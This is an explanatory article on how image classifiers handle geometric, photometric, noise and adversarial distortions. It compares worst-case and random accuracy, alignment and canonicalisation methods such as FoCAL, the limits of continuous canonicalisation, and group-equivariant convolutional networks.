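# How vision systems recognise distorted images, and where their tolerance fails under attack

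## Distortion, invariance and the two ways of measuring tolerance

Image classification is the task of naming what a picture shows. Most current systems use a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled pictures until its outputs match the labels. In use, pictures seldom look quite like the training examples, because the camera tilts, the light fades, or occasionally someone alters the picture on purpose. People can usually still name the object without effort. The problem of getting a machine to do the same is much older than today's networks. Ullman (1986), in *An Approach to Object Recognition*, attributed the difficulty to the very large number of possible views of a single object and to how widely those views can differ.

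### Images and classifiers

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three per pixel. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) represents an image with $P$ pixels and $c$ colour channels as a point in a space of $cP$ dimensions. Most experiments in this field use one of three collections. MNIST holds grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers). CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers). ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 categories, each with about 268,000 numbers at a common working size.

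A classifier $C$ is a function from that space to a set of labels. The network computes a score $F_k(x)$ for every label $k$, and the label with the highest score is the output:

$$C(x) = \arg\max_k F_k(x)$$

A classifier's output switches from one label to another where its two highest scores tie. The images where this happens form the decision boundary, and an image's margin is its distance to the nearest part of that boundary. A distortion moves an image to a different point in the space of possible images, and it causes an error when it moves a correctly classified image across the boundary.

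### Four families of distortion

A distortion is any change to an image that leaves the correct label the same. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so this rotation is not a distortion, and a classifier that still outputs "6" has made a mistake.

Geometric distortion moves the picture's content around. A displacement field $\tau$ describes it by attaching a small arrow to every point $u$, and the distorted image takes its value at $u$ from the place where the arrow ends:

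$$x^{\tau}(u) = x(u + \tau(u))$$

If all the arrows are equal, the image shifts. In a rotation, the arrows get longer with distance from the centre. Turning an image 32 pixels wide by 30 degrees leaves the middle in place and moves the midpoint of each edge by about eight pixels. Smooth bending is the general case, in which neighbouring arrows are nearly alike and the picture stretches in some places and shrinks in others. Alaifari and colleagues measure the size of a field by its longest arrow. They caution that different fields can produce the same image, so this length is only an indirect measure of how different two pictures are.

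Photometric distortion changes an image's pixel values without moving its content. Changes in brightness and contrast are clear examples. Blur also loosely fits this category, since it mixes each pixel's value with those of its neighbours.

Random noise adds an independent random error to some or all pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, explain how the common kinds arise: Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise, a scatter of wrong pixels.

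An adversarial distortion is a change chosen to make a particular classifier $C$ fail. The altered image $x'$ still looks like $x$ to a person, but $C(x') \neq C(x)$. Usually the attacker adds a faint pattern $\delta$, giving $x' = x + \delta$. This family overlaps with the others because "adversarial" describes how the attacker chose the change, whatever it does to the pixels. An attacker can also search for a rotation that causes a misclassification, and the ADef algorithm searches for displacement fields that do so.

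### Invariance and equivariance

Write $T_g x$ for the image $x$ after a transformation $g$, say a shift of five pixels. A function $f$ is invariant to $g$ if its output stays the same:

$$f(T_g x) = f(x)$$

It is equivariant if its output changes in a known, matching way, described by a second transformation $T'_g$:

$$f(T_g x) = T'_g f(x)$$

A phone's photo search should be invariant to shifts, so that a query for "dog" returns the picture whether the dog stands on the left or the right. The outline that an editing program draws around the dog should be equivariant, meaning it moves when the dog moves. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) draws the same contrast between a category label and a segmentation mask, which marks an object's pixels.

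*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) describes invariance as the special case of equivariance in which $T'_g$ does nothing. It also explains why designers rarely want invariance in the early layers of a network. A face is two eyes above a nose above a mouth. If the eye detector gave the same output wherever the eye was, later layers could not check this arrangement. Designers therefore usually keep information about position through most of the network and discard it near the end.

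A system can be stronger in one of these two properties than in the other. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The models were better at recognising that two pictures contained the same object than at recognising that one picture was a rotated copy of the other.

### Allowed sets and pixel norms

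No classifier tolerates every distortion, so a claim of tolerance needs to specify an allowed set, the distortions that the test or guarantee covers. For example, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way combined with shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. Allowed sets also apply to networks that output an embedding (a list of numbers summarising the image) instead of a label. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) defines one of its scores as half the largest distance between the embeddings of any two versions of an image distorted within a chosen range.

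For added patterns the allowed set is normally a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of $\delta$, under one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A limit on the largest-change norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ caps the change to each pixel value separately, so an attacker can change every pixel value by the full amount. A limit on the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$ caps the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread across many. A pattern that stays within such a limit is called a pixel-bounded perturbation. Typical limits on the largest change are 2/255 for ImageNet and between 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST.

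### Why pixel distance is not visual similarity

Suppose a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If the image is shifted one pixel to the right and the pattern continues at the edge, all 1,024 pixels switch between black and white. The largest change to any pixel is then 1, and the Euclidean distance between the two images is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. Both are the maximum possible for greyscale images of this size.

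Now leave the stripes in place and brighten every pixel by 8/255. The largest change is 0.03, and the Euclidean distance is $32 \times 8/255$, or about 1. (Strictly, the white pixels have no room to brighten. If they stay at 1, the distance is 0.7. Added patterns often run into this problem, while a displacement field only rearranges and blends existing values.)

A person would call all three pictures the same stripes, yet the shifted one is about thirty times as far from the original as the brightened one. Shifting the stripes by a second pixel brings the distance back to zero, because the pattern repeats every two pixels.

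Photographs are smoother than stripes, so the effect is weaker in them but still present. When Alaifari and colleagues deformed ImageNet photographs until a standard network, ResNet-101, misclassified them, the largest displacement in each image averaged 0.56 of a pixel. The largest change in pixel value averaged 0.19, about 24 times the usual limit of 2/255. A test that allowed only changes within that limit would have excluded nearly all of these images.

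Researchers disagree about whether images that are close enough in pixel norm always look alike. Engstrom and colleagues accept that they do, and deny only that images which look alike must be close in pixel norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) rejects both claims, because a small perturbation can remove an important edge or corner and so change what people see. Engstrom and colleagues' position seems safe enough at limits as tight as 2/255, but less safe at 0.3, which is nearly a third of the way from black to white.

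Ullman argued in 1986 that a distance measure which put all views of one object close together, and views of different objects far apart, would already amount to a solution of the recognition problem. Assuming that such a measure exists does not explain how to compute it. The measure in question then was Hamming distance, the number of places in which two strings of zeros and ones differ; the shifted stripes differ from the original in all 1,024. *JLD* (2026) partly supports his argument, because it derives a perceptual distance from the output sensitivity of a network that has already learned to see.

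### Random accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Given an allowed set $A$, there are two natural ways to score a classifier on test images $x$ with correct labels $y$. Random accuracy draws the distortion $a$ by chance. Worst-case accuracy counts an image only if the classifier gets it right under every distortion in the set. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average:

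$$\text{random} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\,\mathbb{1}[C(a(x)) = y]$$

$$\text{worst-case} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{a \in A}\,\mathbb{1}[C(a(x)) = y]$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum outside the average over images, which, read literally, selects a single distortion for the whole test set. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) puts the worst case inside the average, so that the worst distortion is selected separately for each image. An attacker who can see the image can choose the distortion this way, and the formula above follows this version.

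Worst-case accuracy can never exceed random accuracy, and it can be far lower. Engstrom and colleagues checked their rotations and shifts on a grid of 31 angles and 5 by 5 positions, 775 settings in all. A classifier that failed on every image at exactly one of these settings would have a random accuracy of 99.9% on that grid and a worst-case accuracy of zero. Which figure matters depends on whether the setting arises naturally or an attacker chooses it.

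Random accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling, but worst-case accuracy is harder because the allowed set is usually far too large to search. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which makes about $10^{3780}$ possible patterns. Researchers therefore run an attack, a procedure that searches for a distortion that causes an error. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, computes which way each pixel value should move to increase the network's error, takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back into the allowed set if it is outside, and repeats.

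The share of images that survive an attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. It includes all the truly safe images, plus an unknown number for which an error exists but the search missed it. A successful attack proves that the image does not count towards worst-case accuracy.

A weak search can miss most of a classifier's failures. Engstrom and colleagues ran three attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier with the same allowed rotations and shifts. A gradient search left 62.69% of images correctly classified, slightly more than the 60.93% left by a single random draw. Taking the worst of ten random draws left 20.13%, and searching the full grid left 2.80%. The gradient search alone would have made the classifier look fairly tolerant. The 2.80% is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the grid doesn't test the angles between its points.

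More computing does not always tighten the bound. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that on images which resist attack, the search often returns to a pattern it has already tried and then repeats the same loop indefinitely. Further steps are then useless, though a different search might still find an error. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended classifier so that errors definitely exist, and running the same attack again. If the attack finds no errors in the altered classifier, its failure on the original is not evidence of tolerance.

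A certificate is a proof that the label of a given image stays the same throughout the allowed set, so the share of images with both a correct label and a certificate is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Papers on this subject use the word "alignment" for two unrelated operations. Geometric alignment acts on the image during recognition. In Ullman's scheme, the system first estimates the transformation that would bring the viewed object into line with a stored model, using as little as the object's dominant orientation or a few matching points. It then looks for the model that fits best, without having to search through all the possible views. Geometric alignment is called canonicalisation when it maps every transformed version of an image to one standard version.

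Alignment regularisation acts on the network, during training. The engineer adds a penalty to the training objective for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its distorted copy, for instance

$$\lambda\,\|f(x) - f(a(x))\|_2^2$$

where $f$ gives the network's scores and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Nothing estimates or undoes the distortion.

A network can label an image correctly under every tested rotation while its outputs change considerably, so accuracy alone does not show how the choice of penalty affects invariance. Wang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with several penalties and tested them on digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. To measure invariance, they took each rotated digit's five nearest neighbours by network output among digits of the same class, and counted how many were copies of the same original. The squared penalty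 above gave 95.1% worst-case accuracy and an invariance score of 65.4%. A penalty based on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two outputs, gave nearly the same accuracy, 93.5%, but an invariance score of 29.1%, close to the minimum of 20%.

### Five views on how to achieve tolerance

Ullman proposed undoing the distortion before recognition, so that the classifier receives objects in a standard position. Cohen and Welling proposed building the tolerance into the network, with layers whose arithmetic guarantees a matching response to a chosen group of transformations. Wang and colleagues train the network to learn tolerance from distorted copies of the training pictures, a practice called data augmentation, and add a penalty to keep the network's outputs similar across copies. Adversarial training uses the most damaging distortion that a search finds for each image.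 Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe it as an inner step that raises the network's error and an outer step that lowers it. The remaining approach is to prove tolerance, as in *DeformRS* (2021), which derives certificates that hold for every displacement field below a stated size.

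## The case for undoing the distortion before recognition

A recogniser that stores 1,000 objects and allows for 36 orientations, 10 sizes and 100 positions of each must make 36 million comparisons for every picture. If it can first work out the orientation, size and position and reverse them, it needs only 1,000. This saving is the core of Ullman's argument for geometric alignment. With alignment, the recogniser needs to store only one view of each object, or a few if the object is solid and looks different from behind.

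He also objected to the main alternative at the time, which described objects by their parts. A dog, a fox and a cat have much the same parts in much the same arrangement, and differ in details such as the shape of the snout. A list of parts loses these details, whereas alignment keeps the whole shape for the final comparison.

### Recognition from three points

Undoing the distortion is simple for printed letters. The system shifts the letter until its centre of mass is at a fixed place and rescales it until its convex hull (the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around it) has a fixed area. It then turns the letter upright, using an axis of symmetry or a long straight stroke, and compares it with one stored copy of each letter. Measures like the centre of mass fail if something covers part of the object, and they cannot correct for an object that turns in three dimensions.

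Ullman's method for that harder case needs only three points. He illustrated it with a program by Daniel Huttenlocher that recognised flat machine parts:

1. **Match.** The program finds salient points on the outline, such as deep notches and sharp bends, and pairs three of them with points of the same type on a stored model.
2. **Solve.** The object's pose has six unknowns: three angles of rotation, two numbers for position in the image and one for scale. Each matched point supplies two equations, one for its horizontal position and one for its vertical position, so three points supply six. If the points do not lie on one line, they fix the pose up to a mirror ambiguity (the object may be tilting towards the camera or away from it).
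3. **Apply.** The program moves the model's entire outline into that pose.
4. **Compare.** It measures how closely the moved outline agrees with the image. The right model should fall almost exactly on top of the object, and a wrong one should not.

The program calculates the pose from three points but checks it using the whole outline, so a wrong model should seldom pass by luck. The risk depends on how accurately the program locates the three points. Grimson, Huttenlocher and Alter (1992), in *Recognizing 3D Objects from 2D Images*, worked out how errors in those points affect the predicted positions of the model's other points. With errors of up to three pixels in an image 500 pixels wide, the region where another model point might land averaged 1,028 square pixels, about the area of a 32 by 32 square. The program has to accept a match anywhere in that region, and in a cluttered picture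 it will often find one by chance.

They then calculated how much clutter the method can tolerate, using a model with 200 features, half of which must find a match. For a given choice of three image points, the chance of a false identification stays below 1% if the picture contains up to about 480 features when errors are at most one pixel, but only 93 at three pixels and 45 at five. These limits are somewhat pessimistic because the method overestimates the regions, but they still show that the alignment step can magnify a small error.

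Jacobs and Basri observe that even finding the points is harder on curved objects. A box has physical edges that stay in the same place on the box as it turns, but the visible edge of a pear is where its surface curves out of sight, which moves across the surface as the pear turns.

### Elastic matching and tangent distance

Animals and faces bend as well as turn. Ullman handled this by joining more anchor points into a mesh of triangles and aligning each triangle separately. In his demonstration, the outline of one rabbit closely matched that of another, but a rocking horse still matched a car poorly, even though he had picked the anchor points by hand for the best possible fit. In *A Pictorial Approach to Object Classification*, Shapira and Ullman divided the correction into a rough alignment for viewpoint and a local adjustment that matches corners and bends in the contour.

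A finer mesh permits more bending, and with enough bending the rocking horse would become a car. Elastic matching guards against this by adding a penalty for distortion. For an image $x$ and a stored model $m$, it looks for the displacement field $\tau$ that minimises

$$S(x,m) = \min_{\tau}\left[\sum_u \big(x(u+\tau(u)) - m(u)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{u \sim v} \|\tau(u)-\tau(v)\|^2\right]$$

where $u \sim v$ means that two pixels are neighbours. The first sum measures how badly the bent image fits the model. The second measures how much neighbouring arrows differ, so shifting the whole image costs nothing and crumpling it costs a lot. The model with the lowest total wins. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much bending still counts as the same object. If it is very large, only shifts are affordable; if it is close to zero, a 1 can turn into a 7 almost for free. Nothing in the formula supplies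 the right value. The designer has to choose it or fit it to labelled examples.

Elastic matching is also slow. A field on a 32 by 32 image has 2,048 unknowns, the search can get stuck at a poor fit, and the system has to repeat it for every model. In the early 1990s Patrice Simard, Yann LeCun and John Denker proposed a much cheaper comparison, the tangent distance. As an image slowly turns, it traces a curve in the space of possible images. The ideal comparison would be between the nearest points of two such curves, one for each image. Tangent distance replaces each curve with the straight line that touches it at the original image:

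$$D(x,m) = \min_{a,b}\,\big\|(x + L_x a) - (m + L_m b)\big\|_2$$

Each column of the matrix $L_x$ gives the rate at which every pixel of $x$ changes as one transformation begins, and the entries of $a$ are the amounts of each transformation to apply. $L_m$ and $b$ do the same for the model. Two shifts, a rotation and a change of scale, applied to both $x$ and the model, give only eight unknowns, which ordinary least squares finds directly.

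The straight line approximates the curve well only near the point where they touch. In the one-pixel stripes from the previous section, an extreme case, the pixels on either side of any given pixel are the same colour, so the usual estimate of the rate of change there (half the difference between those two neighbours) is zero. Allowing for shifts would therefore not reduce the tangent distance between the two striped images, even though shifting one of them by a pixel makes them identical.

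Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, found a related fault that appears when transformations combine. Software that moves an image by a fraction of a pixel usually calculates the new pixel values by bilinear interpolation, which blends the nearest pixels in proportion to their closeness. If black (0) and white (1) stripes, each one pixel wide, move by 0.3 of a pixel in either direction, a black pixel rises to 0.3. The pixel's value therefore has a kink at zero shift, where no straight line can match it on both sides.

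Measuring the kink for each transformation separately and adding the results does not solve this problem. Suppose a rotation moves the picture 0.3 of a pixel to the right at some black pixel, while a shift moves it 0.3 of a pixel to the left. The movements cancel and the pixel stays black, but adding the separate responses would give a rise to 0.6. This error does not become negligible as the transformations get smaller, because it shrinks only in proportion to them.

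Bounja and Sakat corrected the approximation by computing the kink from the total movement at each pixel. They tested the correction by predicting how a network's scores change under small rotations and shifts. It reduced the error in predicting the top label's lead over a chosen rival by 40% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs in the ImageNet categories. Predictions of whether the label would change improved less, with the error rate falling from 11.97% to 10.23% on 16,384 transformed ImageNetV2 images. Measuring the network's response to a tiny step in each combined direction did slightly better, at 10.00%, but took twice as long to set up.

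These experiments measured network scores and did not use tangent distance as the recogniser. But the kink is in the resampled image itself, so a tangent distance computed on sharp images should have it too. Blurring the images first, as is common with tangent distance, makes neighbouring pixels more alike and the kink smaller.

### Spatial transformer networks

All these methods need someone to design the anchor points or the penalty. In *Spatial Transformer Networks*, Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) instead let a network learn to align its own input, using a module with three parts.

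The localisation network takes the input $U$ and outputs the parameters of a transformation, $\theta = f_{\text{loc}}(U)$. For an affine transformation, which covers shifts, rotations, scaling and skew, $\theta$ is six numbers, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_6$.

The grid generator takes each pixel position $(x^t, y^t)$ in the output and computes the position in the input from which its value should come:

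$$x^s = \theta_1 x^t + \theta_2 y^t + \theta_3, \qquad y^s = \theta_4 x^t + \theta_5 y^t + \theta_6$$

The sampler reads the input at those positions. They usually fall between pixels, so it blends the nearest values:

$$V(x^t,y^t) = \sum_{n,m} U_{nm}\,\max(0,\,1-|x^s-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|y^s-n|)$$

Each part of the module has a gradient (almost everywhere), so the classification error can also train the localisation network, without labels for each image's true angle. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Adding the module to one cut its error rate on rotated MNIST digits from 1.2% to 0.7%. On digits with elastic distortion, a version that could bend the image cut the error rate from 1.4% to 1.1%.

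Jaderberg and colleagues allowed the module to be placed at any depth in the network, so it could also transform feature maps, the grids that record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Deeper features carry more information about what the object is and how it is turned, which is a reason to place the module there. But Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) proved in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* that reversing a transformation on feature maps does not, in general, recover the feature maps of the undistorted image.

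One example is a network with two filters, one that detects the letter W and one that detects M. An image of a W produces a response in the W map. When the image is turned upside down, the response appears in the M map instead. Rotating the two maps back puts the response in the right place but leaves it in the M map, because the module can move values within each map but not between maps.

Changes of size cause another problem. A filter that just covers a small letter covers only part of an enlarged one, so it computes its response from different content. Shrinking the feature map afterwards cannot restore what the filter missed. Shifts, however, can be undone in the feature maps, because a convolutional network's maps shift along with the image. In experiments, networks that transformed feature maps handled shifts well but rotation and scaling less well, and their classification accuracy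 suffered. Rotation-invariant features would also avoid the problem, but they would lose the orientation of edges, which later layers usually need.

Finnveden and colleagues recommend estimating the transformation from the deeper features but applying the correction to the original image. Even then, the localisation network is not guaranteed to estimate the same final pose for two differently distorted copies of a picture.

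### Canonicalisation as minimising an energy

Canonicalisation can supply that guarantee. Start with a set of transformations $G$ in which any two combine into a third and each has an inverse, such as the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Let $O(x)$ be the collection of all transformed versions of $x$:

$$O(x) = \{T_g x : g \in G\}$$

Now choose an energy $E$, a function that gives every image a number, and pass only the version with the lowest energy to the classifier:

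$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{z \in O(x)} E(z), \qquad \text{label} = C(\hat{x})$$

Suppose the camera delivers a rotated copy $T_k x$ instead of $x$. Rotating the copy in every possible way produces the same set of images as rotating the original, because undoing $k$ and then applying $g$ turns the copy into $T_g x$. So $O(T_k x) = O(x)$, and the same image has the lowest energy. The classifier therefore gives the same label, even if neither it nor the energy is invariant to rotation.

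The argument requires a unique minimum, or at least a fixed rule for breaking ties. The transformations must also lose no information. Blurring fails this condition because more blurring cannot restore the sharp original. Rotating a square picture by 45 degrees pushes its corners out of the frame, so on real images the guarantee is only approximate at such angles.

Even exact invariance does not guarantee a correct label. If $G$ includes a half turn, a 6 and a 9 of the same shape have identical collections $O(x)$, so they produce the same standard image and receive the same label, which is wrong for one of them. A different failure would occur if the energy were lowest for upside-down photographs. The system would consistently turn every photograph upside down, giving the classifier images of a kind it had rarely encountered in training.

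### FoCAL: choosing the most typical version

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, therefore choose an energy that is low for typical photographs. Their system, FoCAL, uses large networks already trained on huge collections of internet images to estimate how typical an image is. People mostly photograph things upright and in decent light, so upright, well-lit versions should have the lowest energy.

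FoCAL works by varying and ranking. It generates transformed versions of the input, scores them, and gives the best one to an ordinary classifier without retraining anything. It has two energies. One comes from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written label. If $f_c(x)$ is the score for label $c$, then

$$E_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = \alpha\,\underset{c}{\text{mean}}\, f_c(x) - \beta\,\max_c f_c(x)$$

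with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in most of the experiments. This energy falls as the best label pulls ahead of the average. The other comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise. FoCAL adds known noise to a candidate image, has the generator estimate the noise, and uses the squared error as the energy. The estimate tends to be better on images like those in the training data.

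The full energy is a weighted sum of the diffusion and CLIP energies. In a test of recovering an image's rotation, the sum had an average error of 13.5 degrees, compared with 22.6 for the diffusion energy alone and 37.1 for CLIP alone. When there are only eight rotations to check, FoCAL can try them all. For continuous changes such as colour, it uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the energies measured so far to pick the next candidate. This typically takes 50 to 100 evaluations.

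Singhal and colleagues rotated ImageNet images by random multiples of 45 degrees and used only the CLIP energy. The last column gives the accuracy when the system is given the true angle, so the only losses come from the rotation itself.

| Classifier | Upright, plain | Upright, FoCAL | Rotated, plain | Rotated, FoCAL | Rotated, true angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
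| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

FoCAL recovers much of the accuracy lost to rotation, but it lowers accuracy on upright images because it sometimes rotates them unnecessarily. With ResNet-50, accuracy falls by 8.9 points on upright images and rises by 13.4 on rotated ones. These figures imply that using FoCAL on every image improves overall accuracy only if at least 40% of them arrive at a random angle. The threshold is 35% for ViT and 22% for CLIP. CLIP may do better here because the energy comes from a network of the same kind, so the poses it scores best are ones that the classifier handles well. Leaving upright images alone would reduce the loss, and a simple comparison of energies distinguished them from rotated images with 95% accuracy.

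The system can also approximately undo changes that have no exact inverse, such as a change of viewpoint. A generator called TRELLIS builds a three-dimensional model from the single picture, and FoCAL ranks views of that model. Accuracy rose from 12% to 62% on rendered objects seen from their worst angle, and from 5.7% to 49.5% on video frames of real objects.

The second result calls for caution because Singhal and colleagues picked frames for which the classifier gave the right label a probability below 30%. When a classifier fails on the test images, almost any change to them will correct some of its errors. Randomly rotating the same frames raised accuracy to 38.8%, so about three quarters of the improvement needs no intelligent choice of view. Always using one fixed view of the TRELLIS model gave 45.9%, so the ranking added 3.6 points.

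Gains for lighting were smaller, at 9.9 points on average for colour shifts and 4.1 for contrast. FoCAL also looks for typical colours, which aren't always the true ones. In a colour-correction test, its median error was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 for a specialised method.

FoCAL's search over eight rotations, with five diffusion steps each, takes about 56 times the computation of a single classification, or about eight times with CLIP alone. The viewpoint search took 13 seconds per image. Someone also has to decide in advance which kind of transformation to search over. The method works only if at least one candidate resembles the training data, that candidate has lower energy than the unfamiliar ones, and the classifier works best on familiar images. If the energy is wrong for a picture, FoCAL will make the same mistake for every rotated copy.

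### Where the guarantee stops

Canonicalisation guarantees the same output for $x$ and $T_g x$, but guarantees nothing about an image that is merely close to $x$. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, proved that for several common groups every canonicalisation is discontinuous, so two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still have standard versions that are far apart.

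The simplest case is the number line. Treat two numbers as versions of each other if they differ by a whole number, and suppose that a continuous rule $c$ picks one standard number for each family. Then $c(x) - x$ is continuous and always a whole number, so it cannot change, and $c(x) = x + k$ for some fixed $k$. But $x$ and $x+1$ belong to the same family and must have the same standard number, while the formula gives $x+k$ and $x+1+k$. So no continuous rule exists. Keeping only the part after the decimal point, for example, gives a rule that jumps at 1, sending 0.999 to 0.999 but 1.001 to 0.001.

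The main results concern point clouds, sets of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, such as the output of a laser scanner. No continuous canonicalisation exists for:

- reordering the points (the group $S_n$), if $n > 1$ and $d > 1$;
- rotations (the group $SO(d)$), if $n \geq d \geq 2$;
- rotations and reflections together (the group $O(d)$), if $n > d \geq 1$.

Shifts can be undone continuously by moving the first point to the origin. Reordering can also be undone continuously when $d = 1$, by sorting the list of single numbers. Continuous rules also exist for $SO(d)$ and $O(d)$ when there are fewer points than the stated limits.

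The theorem applies to point clouds, so it does not directly settle the matter for pixel images, but the same kind of jump is easy to produce in a photograph. Suppose a nearly round badge is an ellipse with half-axes of 1.00 across and 0.99 up, and has the letter N printed upright on it. If the standard pose has the longer axis horizontal, the badge is already in that pose, and the classifier outputs N. If the badge is then squeezed slightly, so that the half-axis across shrinks from 1.00 to 0.98, the longer axis becomes the vertical one. The alignment step therefore turns the badge by 90 degrees, which turns the N into a Z.

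The two badges would look almost the same to a person, and a classifier without the alignment step would probably read N on both. With the alignment step, the classifier receives a Z and correctly reads it as one. The error comes entirely from a near-tie between two poses during alignment.

Averaging the classifier's scores over a few poses does not necessarily remove the jump. For rotations in the plane, Dym and colleagues proved that no finite set of equally weighted poses preserves continuity for clouds of two or more points. With unequal weights, the scores change smoothly if each pose's weight falls smoothly to zero before the pose drops out of the set. For $n$ points in the plane, $n$ poses are enough. On the badge, the two poses would have nearly equal weights around the tie, so the classifier's scores would be a continuous blend of those for N and Z, which still wouldn't identify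 the printed letter.

The theorem alone does not show that canonicalisation is easy to attack. A jump matters to an attacker only if ordinary images lie near it and the classifier misclassifies the image in the pose on the other side. The error analysis by Grimson and colleagues makes the concern plausible, since errors of a few pixels in three anchor points were enough to displace the rest of a model widely, but it deals only with measurement error. The experiments on FoCAL do not test attacks either, only rotation, viewpoint, colour, contrast and the change from day to night.

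An attacker targeting FoCAL directly would look for a faint pattern that gives a wrongly turned version of the image the lowest energy. Both energies come from neural networks, so a gradient search for such a pattern is possible in principle. The attack would have to target the energy as well as the classifier, because choosing the lowest-energy candidate is a sudden switch with no useful gradient. An attack that followed only the classifier's gradient might fail for that reason alone, much as the gradient search over rotations did in Engstrom and colleagues' comparison.

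This approach estimates the transformation, reverses it on the pixels, and trains the classifier on the resulting pose. It suits problems where the designer can list the possible transformations, each has an inverse, and one pose clearly stands out, as with a scanned page of text. When two poses are almost equally plausible, the system should keep both.

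## The case for building invariance into the network

Canonicalisation requires choosing a pose before the classifier can name the object, and a near-tie between two poses can lead to the wrong choice. A network whose arithmetic treats every pose alike doesn't require this choice. Its designer starts from a known symmetry, such as that a dog is still a dog when it moves across the picture, and chooses layers that guarantee it. The guarantee covers every image, including those unlike anything in the training set, whereas a network that learned the same rule from examples might apply it only to images similar to those examples.

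Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, on this principle in the early 1980s. He argued that because all its layers were convolutional, shifting the pattern would not affect the final response. In modern networks, a shift often does change the response, as Azulay and Weiss showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018). Much of this sensitivity comes from downsampling, which networks use to save computation.

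### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. For a one-dimensional image $x$ and a filter $\psi$, its output at position $u$ is

$$(x*\psi)(u)=\sum_v x(v)\,\psi(u-v)$$

Now shift the image by $s$ pixels, so that the value at $v$ is $x(v-s)$. Writing $w$ for $v-s$, the output becomes

$$\sum_w x(w)\,\psi(u-s-w)=(x*\psi)(u-s)$$

which is the old output shifted by $s$. The layer is therefore equivariant to shifts. This holds for any filter weights, so training can change them freely. Operations that treat every position separately and identically also preserve it, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

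Pooling converts equivariance into invariance. Global pooling adds up a filter's responses over the whole image, and the total is the same wherever the responses occur. A network of convolutions and ReLUs followed by global pooling is exactly invariant to shifts, as long as nothing leaves the frame.

Local pooling gives only partial invariance. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small window, often two pixels by two. The output stays the same if an eye detector's peak moves within a window, but changes if the peak crosses into the next one.

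### Extending the argument to rotations

Cohen and Welling applied the same reasoning to quarter turns. Their group p4 contains every combination of a shift and a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees, and p4m adds mirror reflections. A group convolution compares the image with the filter in each of these positions:

$$(x*\psi)(g)=\sum_v x(v)\,\psi(g^{-1}v)$$

Here $g$ is one combination of shift and rotation, and $g^{-1}v$ is the point that $g$ carries to $v$. Each filter produces four maps under p4, one per rotation, or eight under p4m. Rotating the image by 90° rotates each map by 90° and shifts the four maps cyclically. Later layers take these stacks of maps as input, so their filters sum over rotations as well as positions, as in the formulas of *Deeply Supervised Rotation Equivariant Network for Lesion Segmentation in Dermoscopy Images* (2018).

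Tracking the maps in this way solves the problem that Finnveden and colleagues found in spatial transformers, where rotating the feature maps back left a response in the wrong map. In a group network, the upside-down version of each filter has its own place in the cycle, so the layer's arithmetic accounts for the response moving from one map to another.

The last layer can pool over the rotations to give an invariant label. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes this design for microscope images of tissue, which have no right way up. The design would not suit digits, because it would confuse 6 with 9.

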